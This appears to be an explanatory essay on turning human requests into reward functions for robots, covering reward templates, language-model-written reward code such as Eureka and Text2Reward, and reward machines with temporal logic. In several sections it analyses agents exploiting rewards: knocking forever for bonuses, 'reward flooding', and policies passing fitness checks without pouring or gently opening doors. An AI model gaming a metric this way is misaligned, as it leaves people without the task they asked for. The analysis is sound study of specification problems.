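# Reward Templates and the Human Intentions They Cannot Express

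## Turning what a person says into a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring the results of its actions and shifting its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. People mostly state their wishes in words, so someone or something has to turn those words into a scoring rule. Engineers usually choose a family of scoring rules beforehand, called a reward template, and then pick one rule from it to represent the request. The family might consist of short programs over given variables, state machines, weighted sums of features, or lists of graded criteria. Any template can express some human intentions but not others, where an intention is whatever a person wants a system to do or avoid, whether or not they have put it into words.

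Suppose an office worker asks a robot for coffee and adds some conditions: put the cup on my desk, keep it away from the laptop, knock before entering any room, carry it carefully, and come back later if my guest is upset. The desk condition looks easy to express as a reward, since it only requires checking where the cup is at the end. The laptop condition looks nearly as easy because it requires measuring a distance, although that distance matters throughout the trip. The knocking condition depends on the order of two events. "Carefully" might mean slowly, or level, or with a firm grip, and the office worker may not know which. The guest condition looks hardest, because the robot would have to judge a stranger's mood and then postpone the delivery.

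People also leave many requirements unsaid. Someone who asks a robot to bring a cup of coffee usually doesn't add that it shouldn't spill. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed people demonstrations of physical tasks and had them write the instructions they would give another human. As the tasks grew, the writers compressed their instructions more and left more for the listener to infer. The robot policies in that study follow commands directly, without a reward function. They handled phrases that depend on the scene, such as "the bin on the left", fairly well, but did much worse when an instruction omitted the action or ran several steps together.

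### Policy, reward and return

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function gives a number to what the robot does at each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole run. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Let the reward be 1 at the step when the cup reaches the desk, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.9. The direct route takes three steps and passes over the laptop on the second. Its rewards are 0, 0, 1, so its return is 0.9², or 0.81. A detour around the laptop takes five steps and has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Training on this reward function favours the direct route, because nothing in the function concerns the laptop.

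Subtracting 0.3 at any step that passes over the laptop lowers the direct route to −0.27 + 0.81 = 0.54, below the detour's 0.66. With a penalty of only 0.1, the direct route would still win, 0.72 to 0.66. The break-even penalty is about 0.17. Turning "Keep it away from the laptop" into a penalty therefore requires someone to choose its size.

When outcomes depend on chance, the best policy is the one with the highest average return. If the robot drops the cup on one in ten direct trips and earns nothing on those trips, the direct route's average return under the original reward function is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, which is still higher than the detour's.

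Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour it helps to represent, much as a sentence has meaning through the state of affairs it describes. In the coffee example, doubling every reward changes the returns but not the ranking of routes. A template can therefore express an intention when one of its reward functions ranks behaviours as the intention does.

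### What a template consists of

A template has a vocabulary, rules for combining the items in it, and a way of adding up the results. All of these are easy to see in a small system that MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues describe in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*. A simulated robot lives in a home with coloured rooms and movable objects. The vocabulary is a set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an object is yellow, whether a room is red, or whether an object is in a room. A designer supplied two kinds of task, going to a room and taking an object to a room. The second has this reward function:

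$$R(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if blockInRoom}(?o,\,?r) \text{ holds in } s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the situation before the action *a*, and *s′* is the situation after it. The symbols ?o and ?r are blanks for an object and a room, and further tests joined by "and" limit what can fill them. For example, "Take the yellow chair to the red room" requires ?o to be yellow and ?r to be red. The total is the discounted sum above, averaged over chance outcomes.

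The translator turns a person's words into one member of the template. It can be a human engineer, a parser or a language model. MacGlashan and colleagues used IBM Model 2, a statistical model from the 1990s for translating between human languages, treating strings of test names as the foreign language.

### Four ways to lose an intention

An intention can fail to reach the reward function for reasons that call for quite different repairs.

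- Vocabulary gap: the template has no symbol for something the person cares about. A reward function over the positions of objects has no place for the temperature of the coffee. Someone has to add a symbol, together with a way of deciding from sensor data whether it is true at a given moment (grounding).
- Structure gap: the symbols exist, but the template cannot combine them in the way required. A template may contain tests for "knocking" and "inside the room" and still offer no way to put one before the other. The repair is a richer set of combining rules, for example reward machines, which keep track of what has already happened.
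- Aggregation gap: no sum of step-by-step rewards, averaged over chance, gives the required ranking of policies. Suppose the office worker is equally happy with coffee at nine or at ten but dislikes not knowing which, and each morning counts as one run. A robot that tosses a coin every morning earns the average of the two returns, and an average cannot lie below both. Here the designer has to change what training maximises.
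- Translation error: the intention is expressible, but the translator chose the wrong member of the template.

The aggregation gap is the least intuitive of these. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves related limits for rewards that depend only on the current step.

More data or a better translator mends only translation errors. The reason is visible in the way Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, write down the designer's problem:

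$$R^\star \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

*I* is the instruction, *E* is the environment, *L* is the learning procedure that produces a policy from a reward function, and *S* scores how well that policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The search runs over 𝓡, the space of available reward functions. A better translator gets closer to the best reward function in 𝓡 but cannot do better than it. More recordings of people saying "keep it away from the laptop" will help a translator recognise the request, but if no reward function in 𝓡 captures the request, the translator will still produce one that doesn't match it.

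*Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) gives a plain example of translation error. Its simplified model learned from six sentences, three about taking a star-shaped toy to a green room and three about going to the green room. Given the command "Go with the star to green", the model scored two candidate reward functions by how probable each made the words, one word at a time. The reward for merely going to the room came out about 25 times as probable, so the agent went there and left the star behind. The other candidate was the right one, but the model had given too much weight to the word "go". A translator that took sentence structure into account could have avoided the mistake without any change to the template.

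Extra evidence about what the person meant can help in the same way. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines commands with demonstrations of the task, on the grounds that language alone is often too ambiguous to specify a preference.

### From English commands to blanks in a form

Early systems that followed spoken or written commands often mapped them to sequences of actions, which tended to fit only the situation at hand. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) instead mapped commands to reward functions, learning from demonstrations of commands being carried out. A reward function specifies the desired outcome and leaves the choice of actions to a planner, so the same command could work in a new environment, and even on a robot with a different set of actions. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* describes the method as machine translation into logical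 expressions that also serve as the reward function.

In *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, Williams, Gopalan and colleagues widened the range of sentences that could be turned into reward functions. Their parser could build comparisons, such as "the biggest room", and nested descriptions, such as the room that the block is in. Every reward function still gave 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise. The team deliberately left out the path to the goal and acknowledged that this made the reward functions less expressive.

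Their data collection suited that choice rather well. Crowd workers saw pictures of a scene before and after a task and wrote a command that would turn one into the other. The team collected 2,211 commands and discarded 174 as wrong or too vague. On the remaining 2,037, which covered 23 tasks, the parser reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.82. This score measures how well the parser translated the commands. It is little evidence of what the template omits, since people who see only a before and an after have little reason to mention how the robot should move.

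Large language models then removed most of the need for a specially trained translator. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 set the numbers in a reward function whose terms engineers had already written:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Each *r* measures how far the robot is from some target ψ. For body height it is simply the actual height minus the desired one. The function *n* turns the miss into a penalty that is smallest when the miss is zero, and *w* is the weight of that penalty. The language model works in two stages. It first completes a form that describes the motion in English, and then, under a second prompt, converts the completed form into calls to a fixed list of functions. For a robot arm with a hand, the form comes to roughly this:

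- The palm should be close to ___ (choose from apple, banana, box, bowl, drawer handle, faucet handle and a couple of fixed positions).
- Object 1 should be close to object 2.
- Optional: rotate either object by ___ degrees, or lift it to ___ metres.
- Optional: the drawer or faucet should be open, or closed.

The template cannot express the coffee request as it stands, because neither the cup nor the laptop is on the list of objects and the accompanying rules forbid the model to invent any. An engineer could add both names in a minute, and the template could then express "put the cup on my desk" as one object close to another. It still could not express keeping the cup away from the laptop, because the only term relating two objects rewards bringing them together, and weights cannot be negative. The positions of both objects are available but the template cannot combine them as needed, so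 this is a structure gap, even though the request looked second easiest. The general equation could include a new term that is zero whenever the cup is at least half a metre from the laptop, but the prompt also forbids the model to invent functions.

Yu and colleagues note that their design does not support rewards that change over time, so it also cannot express the order of steps. In one demonstration, the arm puts an apple in a drawer and shuts it, but a person supplied the order by giving four instructions in turn: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go and move away, and close the drawer. Each instruction produced new reward code, and no reward function contained the whole sequence.

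The team needed something like "carefully" when they moved to real hardware. Their planner produced motions too violent for the machine, so they wrote an extra term by hand that penalises the arm for exceeding set speeds and encourages objects to move slowly. That term captures one sense of the word, but only after engineers had noticed the problem and decided what to measure. They list "walk gracefully" as a separate difficulty, because people struggle to describe it in language at all, and suggest that users might show a video instead.

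The rules for the arm do not require the model to report a request that does not fit the template. When the model is unsure of a value, it must use its best judgement. If a person asked for distance from the laptop, the model would therefore most likely write a valid, runnable reward function that omits the laptop condition, and no error message would appear.

The system handled 90% of 17 test tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline that called ready-made robot skills. The tasks included sitting, spinning, lifting a paw, flipping an object and opening a drawer. The team designed the tasks, and each ends in a pose, position or speed that the reward template can specify. The 90% therefore measures how well the system translates and carries out requests that the template can express.

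Within that range, better translation clearly helped. When the researchers removed the form-filling stage, the model often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. Such a reward function ranks the outcomes correctly but gives the planner no intermediate reward to guide it. Restoring the form fixed much of this without changing the list of terms.

### Why engineers accept a fixed form

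Yu and colleagues acknowledge that constraining the space of rewards makes their system more stable but somewhat less flexible. A large part of the appeal is that a constrained space requires little training data. MacGlashan and colleagues taught their simulated robot with seven commands, though this was a preliminary test with one of the authors as trainer. Williams and colleagues taught a real robot two behaviours from six labelled demonstrations, and Yu and colleagues used prompts without any training pairs.

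A fixed form also allows checks that need little computation. Williams and colleagues accepted a candidate reward function only if its goal test was false in the "before" scene and true in the "after" scene, which takes no planning or training. Some forms also make rewards easier to optimise. Rewards that depend only on the latest step suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the solutions to the shorter problems left after each step. Abel and Ho observe that much of the history of reward has had more to do with such computational convenience than with expressive power.

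The main alternative is a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour from demonstrations or human comparisons. Lee and colleagues object that these models take a lot of compute to run inside fast simulators and are hard to correct when the resulting policy misbehaves, whereas reward code needs little compute and people can read it. Readability helps when an entry is wrong, but it helps less when one is missing, because every line of a completed template can be correct even if none mentions the laptop.

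Yu and colleagues said the next step was to write reward functions reliably from scratch. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code, took that step later in 2023. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) counts rewards written by language models as one of six families of robot-learning technique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the activity as compiling verbal descriptions into executable reward functions. Many of these systems no longer use templates with blanks to fill in, but they often still have a fixed vocabulary. The prompt in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) lets the model write its own function but restricts the inputs to attributes of the environment it has been shown: "Under no circumstance can you introduce new input variables."

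## Reward functions written as code by language models

A language model that can write its own code can express the goal of keeping the cup away from the laptop in one line, which subtracts a penalty whenever the two are less than half a metre apart. Yu and colleagues' template could not express this goal. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known system of this kind, Eureka, and described it as free of reward templates. But its reward functions still come from a fixed family, the short programs that a model can write using the variables a simulator exposes.

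### How Eureka searches

Eureka starts from two texts. One is a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The other is the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes. A script cuts away the rest, including any reward code already there. The search then goes round a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some of them crash, but in every environment the team tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
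2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each working function.
3. A fitness function that comes with the task scores each policy. For the running task it measures forward progress, and for a cabinet it checks whether the door has opened past a set point.
4. The system keeps the function with the best score and writes a text summary of its training, listing the value of each reward term and the fitness at regular intervals.
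5. GPT-4 receives that function, the summary and some advice on reading it, and writes 16 new functions.

Each run has five rounds, and the team made five runs per task, producing 400 candidate reward functions for each task. The advice in the last step is fairly mechanical. The model should rescale, rewrite or drop any term whose value hardly changes during training, and rewrite the whole reward function if success stays near zero. When the team fed back only the fitness numbers, without the term-by-term summary, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

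In a task with two robot hands, a kettle and a bucket, training on the benchmark's reward function succeeded 11% of the time. Eureka started from that function, and after one round the success rate was 91%. The new function used the same 13 variables with different scaling and weights. Ma and colleagues suspect that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

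Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's reward functions matched or beat those of human experts on 24, with an average improvement of 52%. The team also built a slot-filling baseline based on Yu and colleagues' design. They gave its form a "far from" option, which the laptop condition lacked, and modelled its terms on the experts' rewards. The baseline still did much worse than Eureka on the harder tasks, so the freedom to write code clearly helped.

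However, the fitness function used to select Eureka's best reward functions was also used to score them, and the experts' reward functions had not been selected by a search of 400 candidates. The 83% figure measures how well Eureka raises a score that someone has already defined.

### Feedback in words

Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka without a fitness score. A person watched the simulated humanoid and typed a comment, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward function in reply. The first function produced something like a forward squat jump, so the person asked for running. GPT-4 added terms for alternating legs, an upright torso and feet on the ground. The robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, in what the person called a duck walk. GPT-4 rewarded height, and the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then penalised uneven use of the legs but dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the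 person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

The team showed 20 students videos of the resulting robot and of the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot that had learned from comments, although it ran a bit slower. The fitness function for this task measured only forward progress, so the automatic search did not favour a stable gait over a fast, ugly one.

The exchange also contains a mistake that seems to have gone unnoticed. The line penalising jumping is commented "both feet off the ground" and reads entries 54 and 55 of the robot's observations. According to the team's printed simulator code, those entries hold forces at two joints, and the force-sensor readings only begin at entry 75. The simulator probably exposed what the line needed and GPT-4 picked the wrong numbers, which makes this a translation error. It survived every later round, even though the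 person spotted the missing torso penalty. A reader who trusts the comments in reward code can miss an error like this.

### Where a general programming language stops helping

Python can compute almost anything. The remaining limits come from what surrounds the reward function: which variables go in, how often the simulator calls it, how it combines its terms, and how the system chooses among candidates. The office worker's request to knock before entering runs into all of these. A first attempt might look like this:

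```
def reward(cup, desk, hand, door):
    delivered = 1 if distance(cup, desk) < 0.05 else 0
    knocking  = 1 if touching(hand, door) else 0
    return delivered + w * knocking
```

The third line requires the position of the robot's hand. Eureka's prompt bans new input variables, as *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* does. If the simulator represents the robot as a wheeled base with a cup on top, no variable describes a knock, so the model has to leave the line out. Even a better programmer could not add it from inside the function, because the necessary variables are missing.

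Suppose the simulator does expose the hand. The simulator calls the function once per step, with the values at that step. The robot is at the door, three steps from delivery, and γ = 0.9 as before. Going straight in has a return of 0.81. Knocking for one step first has a return of w + 0.9 × 0.81, or w + 0.729, which is better only if w is above 0.081. After the knock, the robot is still at the door and the function receives the same values, so knocking again is better under the same condition. The best policy therefore knocks forever if w is above 0.081 and never knocks if w is below it, so no weight makes the robot knock once and then go in.

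Penalising entry doesn't help either, because the function cannot distinguish announced entries from unannounced ones. Some simulators expose a little history (the humanoid's code includes its distance to the target one step earlier), but only if someone chose to store it. Without the relevant history, this is a structure gap.

An engineer could repair it by adding a variable, `knocked`, that the simulator sets to true after a knock. The last line then becomes:

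```
    return delivered - p * (entering and not knocked)
```

With p = 0.1, walking straight in is worth 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71 and knocking first is worth 0.729, so the robot knocks. If the robot needs two steps to free a hand and knock, knocking first is worth only 0.656 and the robot walks in. The office worker stated a rule, but under the weighted sum the robot breaks it whenever doing so saves enough time. A penalty of 10 would enforce the rule in both cases and could be written in Python, but Eureka tells the model that it must rescale any term much larger than the others.

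Finally, someone has to write the fitness function:

```
def fitness(cup, desk):
    return 1 if distance(cup, desk) < 0.05 else 0
```

If a candidate with no term for knocking produces a policy that delivers the coffee on 96 mornings out of 100, and one that penalises unannounced entry produces a policy that delivers on 91, Eureka keeps the first. The template could express the request, and GPT-4 did express it in the second candidate, but the selection step discarded that candidate.

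Several of the real fitness functions check about this little. In the kettle task, the robot is told to pour water into the bucket, with small balls standing in for the water. The fitness function used to measure the rise from 11% to 91% checks only whether the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy could pass without pouring anything.

Another task, DoorOpenInward, is officially described as shutting an open door, but its fitness function requires a door-handle distance above 0.5, which looks more like a door standing open. However GPT-4 interprets the description, the search will favour reward functions that satisfy the fitness function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs a fitness function that people can easily define, and they give "running in a stable gait" as an example of an aim that is hard to define.

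### Which corrections have something to attach to

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023), published a month before Eureka, relied on people to judge the results. An expert describes the environment as a set of Python classes. For a cube-stacking task, these include the position and speed of each cube, the robot's fingers, how far the gripper is open, and a test for whether it is holding something. GPT-4 uses these to write a reward function, a policy trains on it, and a user watches a video of the policy and says what to change. Before any corrections, the generated functions did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

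Reward functions written as code can branch as well as add terms. Xie and colleagues took expert reward functions for six tasks and removed every if-else statement, leaving plain sums of terms. The sums worked on three simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, and failed on the three harder ones. Branches let a function reward reaching first, then grasping, then lifting, so a policy can learn the task in stages. The experiment shows that policies struggled to learn the harder tasks from sums, but not that a sum would rank the finished behaviours wrongly.

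Whether a correction changes the code depends largely on whether the environment description contains something the correction can refer to. The first three corrections below come from Xie and colleagues, who tested the first two and gave the third as an illustration. The rest are from the coffee example.

| Correction | What the code can refer to |
|---|---|
| Release cube A after stacking it | The grasp test and the gripper opening |
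| Lie down with the torso the other way up | The torso's orientation |
| Open the cabinet by its handle | The handle's position |
| Carry the cup more carefully | Its speed or tilt, if either is what the person meant |
| Don't come in when my guest is upset | Nothing |

In the cube task, the robot stacked the cube but kept holding it. The original function required release for success but also rewarded every step on which the gripper held the cube. After the first correction, GPT-4 added a reward for letting go. After a second comment asked for more intermediate reward, it included the gripper opening in the reward. Success rose from zero to almost 100% with reward functions that GPT-4 had written after seeing a worked example from another task. Both corrections fixed translation errors, since the necessary symbols had been available from the start.

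Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, acting as users who could see only the video and the learning curve. People who have built an environment are unlikely to ask for something it lacks, but an office worker might.

Their error analysis suggests what might happen then. Of 100 functions that GPT-4 wrote without an example, 3% referred to an attribute that did not exist and 6% used an attribute from a different class. Running the code exposes such errors, and the system sends the error message back to GPT-4 until the code runs, which cut the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero. Most of these errors were probably naming mistakes. But if a model writes `guest.mood` and receives an error, the error can show that the available vocabulary has no term for something the reward needs. The repair loop requires only that the code run, so the next version could drop the term or substitute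 the robot's distance from the guest. Either change would remove the error message, which was the evidence of the gap.

On a door-opening task, one generated function left out the last stage of the expert's function, in which the robot steadies the door. Learning became easier and the results beat the expert's, so an omission can even look like an improvement. Xie and colleagues list as a limitation that the symbols may not cover every aspect of the reward.

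### Searching the same space better

Much of the later work tries to find good functions more reliably. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, point out that Eureka builds each round only on the best function from the round before, so a bad round can lose earlier progress. Their system keeps a pool of the five best functions so far and gives the language model three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual terms, a Guardian makes cautious adjustments to the current best, and an Evolver combines two functions from the pool. Each round still produces 16 candidates, with more from the Explorer early and more from the other two later.

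On six tasks from the IsaacGym simulator, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where a bare success signal scores 0 and the experts' reward functions score 1. In these runs, which used the model Qwen3-Max, Eureka fell below the experts on two of the six tasks. In the original study it matched or beat them on every IsaacGym task, so the results seem to depend a good deal on the model and on luck.

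R2E scored 1.00 on the cabinet task, against Eureka's 0.38. It searches the same space better but doesn't expand what a reward function can express. Its candidate reward functions still use the simulator's variables, and a task metric still determines which ones are kept. If that metric resembles Eureka's, which measures only how far the cabinet has opened, wrenching the door open counts as much as opening it gently.

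*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why individual reward functions go wrong. The experiments used small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end. Two faults recurred. One was reward flooding, in which the agent collects intermediate bonuses without completing the task, like the robot that knocks forever. The other was misreading the interface, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the humanoid's feet.

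The system trains briefly on each reward function and checks for warning signs. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, it warns the language model about possible flooding and asks for a revision. On one key-and-door task, success rose from 2.3% with no intermediate rewards to 97.6% after revision. On a harder task, it rose from 31.2% with a single generated function to 86.7% after revision.

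The diagnosis looks less important in light of the controls than it does from those figures alone. Adding a fixed list of common faults to the prompt achieved much of the same gain. When Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot and revising versions the same background information, across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generated rewards could also make agents perform worse. In a simple world with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no extra reward, 38% with a one-shot function and 54% after revision.

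Success on the first key-and-door task depended far more on which reward function the model wrote than on the training run, with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between functions and 0.3 between runs. Translation errors are evidently common even where the template is adequate, so better search could help considerably, but only with those errors.

### Replacing the fitness score

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object that Eureka needs a person to supply the metric for good performance. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the robot and the objective in ordinary language, with no source code. Language models write the reward functions and invent the metrics used to rank the resulting policies. LEARN-Opt performed about as well as Eureka or better, but the average candidate reward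 function failed, so the system needed several runs to find good ones.

This removes a person's work and could remove their oversight too. The cup-on-desk fitness function doesn't measure knocking, but LEARN-Opt might produce a metric for it if the office worker's description mentions it. However, the metrics are computed from numerical records of states, actions and observations, so they can't detect a knock that leaves no trace in those records. Language models also write both the rewards and the metrics, so one misreading of the request could end up in both. LEARN-Opt can therefore widen what the search selects for, but the reward functions can still refer only to the same recorded variables.

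The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues goes further by having a model review videos of the robot. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing it to a target. It then writes four or eight candidate reward functions per round. After training, it scores every subtask in each policy's videos from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The agent selects the candidate with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise both the code and the subtasks.

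Lee and colleagues compared this with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks, using the same language model and computing budget. Both did well on the tabletop tasks, although only the new system plugged in a charger. They differed more on the humanoid tasks. Eureka's humanoid threw the package to its target, while the new system's humanoid pushed it, as instructed. Success rates were similar, but the new system scored higher on following the instruction. GPT-4.1 gave those scores from videos, so the comparison favours a system that had already selected its policies by a similar judgement. Still, throwing a package clearly departs from an instruction to push it, and a success test that checks only where the package ends up cannot detect the difference.

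In the formula for the designer's problem, this changes *S*, the score that compares behaviour with the instruction, but not 𝓡, the space of reward functions. The rewards are still weighted sums computed from the simulator's state. A model watching the video could see a robot walk in without knocking and give it a lower score. If the simulator drew faces, the model might also see that the guest was upset. But if the reward function receives no variable that differs between an upset guest and a calm one, it cannot reward staying outside in one case and entering in the other, even if the judge reports the fault in every round.

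### Giving the function a memory

One way round these limits is to have the model write the robot's behaviour directly. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a coding agent looks at images from failed attempts and rewrites the controller, the program that moves the arm, without using a reward function. Such a program can make the robot knock before entering. The agent can also rewrite the code that extracts information from the camera, so its vocabulary is less fixed. The method succeeded on every attempt at two tasks and on 91% of attempts at a third, cube stacking. Kumar accepts lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

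A smaller change keeps the reward function. The interface that Wang and colleagues used passes it a dictionary, a set of named values that lasts from one step to the next and resets when a run ends. Their purpose was to let the code pay a bonus once, for instance for picking up a key, and then stop. The same device can handle the knock:

```
def reward(cup, desk, hand, door, entering, state):
    if touching(hand, door):
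        state["knocked"] = True
    r = 1 if distance(cup, desk) < 0.05 else 0
    if entering and not state.get("knocked"):
        r -= p
    return r, state
```

No engineer has to add a `knocked` variable to the simulator, because the function keeps its own record. The reward can now depend on the order of events, provided that the function can recognise each event when it happens. The function still has the same inputs. In the grid worlds, these were the agent's local view and a short list of extra fields, including its position, what it was carrying and a description of events in words. Extra inputs did not always help the model, since removing the event descriptions made no difference on one task and improved the results on another.

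## Reward machines and temporal logic

The dictionary that Wang and colleagues pass to their reward code can hold any record the code's author chooses. A reward machine, a form of reward function that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, records only which of a fixed number of states it is in, and events move it from one state to another. It therefore cannot express some intentions, but people can draw it on a page and learning algorithms can exploit its structure.

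### A machine for knocking

A reward machine has a finite set of states *U*, a start state and two rules:

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{P} \to U \qquad\qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{P} \to \mathbb{R}$$

*P* is a set of propositions, such as "the robot knocks", that are true or false at each step, and 2^*P* is the set of all their possible combinations. The first rule gives the next state and the second gives the reward for that move. A labelling function takes the situation before an action, the action and the situation afterwards, and returns the propositions that are true. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) uses a slightly more general definition, in which each move selects a whole reward function instead of a single number.

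"Knock before entering any room", combined with the delivery, needs four states: Unannounced (the start), Announced, Done and Broken.

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | The robot knocks | Announced | 0 |
| Unannounced | The robot enters a room | Broken | 0 |
| Unannounced | The cup is on the desk | Done | 1 |
| Announced | The robot enters a room | Unannounced | 0 |
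| Announced | The robot walks away from the door | Unannounced | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns no reward. Entering a room or walking away resets the machine, because a knock at one door shouldn't count at another.

Suppose the robot starts at the door, knocks, enters, crosses the room and puts down the cup. The machine moves to Announced, returns to Unannounced, stays there for a step and ends in Done. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, so the return is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the robot enters without knocking, the machine moves to Broken at the first step, and the return is 0 even though the cup reaches the desk two steps later. The return is also 0 if the robot keeps knocking forever.

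With the coded penalty of 0.1, a robot that needed two steps to knock walked straight in. Under this machine it knocks, because knocking earns 0.656 and barging in earns nothing. However, an office worker whose robot has barged in presumably still wants the coffee, and in the Broken state the robot has no reason to deliver it. An engineer could give a reward of 0.2 for a delivery from Broken. The robot would then skip the knock only if knocking took at least 16 extra steps, so its behavior would again depend on a number the engineer chose.

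The policy needs the machine's state as an input, along with the robot's situation. Otherwise, its input when the robot is standing at the door would be the same whether or not the robot had already knocked. Including the machine's state also makes the reward depend only on the current step again, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

An algorithm can also use each experience several times. The one that Camacho and colleagues build on keeps a separate set of value estimates for each machine state. After every step, it works out what the reward and next machine state would have been from each machine state, and updates every set of estimates. One walk through a door therefore updates the estimates for entering with a knock and for entering without one. In two grid worlds and a continuous world of moving balls, the algorithm clearly beat standard Q-learning that had the machine's state as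 an input. Camacho and colleagues also added a bonus for progress through the machine, which sped up learning in the grid worlds but not in the continuous one.

### Describing the order of events in a formula

Writing out a table of states soon becomes tedious. Camacho and colleagues show that software can translate many formal languages into reward machines, including linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. Three of its operators do most of the work:

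- "Always": *always (not over the laptop)* is true of a run if the cup never passes over the laptop.
- "Eventually": *eventually (cup on desk)* is true if the cup is on the desk at some point.
- "Until": *(not enter) until knock* is true if the robot does not enter before its first knock, and does knock at some point.

The last formula covers only the first room. To cover every room, the formula has to impose the same condition again after each entry. But "until" requires the second event to happen, so under a literal version the robot would have to knock once more after its final visit. The formula needs an exception for a robot that never enters another room.

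The English wording of an instruction can suggest the wrong temporal operator. Camacho and colleagues translate "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" as *always (night implies in the shed)*, which doesn't use the "until" operator.

A designer attaches a number to each formula, and the agent receives that number as a reward whenever its history so far makes the formula true. This can give the agent rewards the designer didn't intend. In one task, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, and the formula needs an extra clause to stop the agent from collecting the reward again for being in the office.

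In the worst case, the number of states in the translated machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although existing tools work well in practice. Combining formulas multiplies their state counts, so three formulas that need four states each may produce a machine with 64.

For runs that end, LTL can also express somewhat less than the machines can. A machine with two states can check whether the robot has knocked an even number of times, which no LTL formula over knocks can do. Regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, can express exactly what the machines can.

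### The kitchen and the office

A person can choose the right language and still write the wrong formula. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, give the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write this, where 𝓕 means "eventually":

$$\phi_1 = \mathcal{F}\big(\text{kitchen} \wedge \mathcal{F}(\text{office})\big)$$

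The formula requires a visit to the kitchen with a visit to the office after it. But it is also true of a robot that goes to the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. The corrected formula adds that the robot must stay out of the office until it has been in the kitchen, with 𝓤 for "until":

$$\phi_2 = \phi_1 \wedge \big(\neg\,\text{office} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \text{kitchen}\big)$$

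| Route | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, office | True | True |
| Office, kitchen | False | False |
| Office, kitchen, office | True | False |

This is a translation error, since LTL can express the intended order with the same two symbols. Someone who tested φ₁ on only the first two routes would think it correct. With the same error, the formula in the coffee example would accept a robot that walks in, knocks on the inside of the door, goes out and comes in again.

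Whether the looser form is a mistake depends on what the person wants. Camacho and colleagues use it for a task in which an agent makes a bridge by collecting wood and iron and then using a factory. Their formula also accepts an agent that visits the factory too early, as long as it returns with both materials. That seems harmless, since the agent still makes the bridge.

Menghi and colleagues' remedy is a catalogue of 22 patterns with ready-made formulas, drawn from 245 mission descriptions in robotics papers. The patterns could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications. The catalogue also helps developers resolve ambiguities in English instructions. "Visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not imply an order, and a developer must decide whether it does before picking a pattern.

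### Two counts that a finite machine cannot compare

Suppose the office worker says "Knock as many times as you were asked to", and people make their requests one at a time before the robot sets off. Zero to five requests make six possible cases, so a reward machine with five states must end up in the same state in at least two of them. Suppose those two are two requests and five. From then on the machine gives the same rewards for the same knocks in both cases, so if two knocks are enough after two requests, they are also enough after five.

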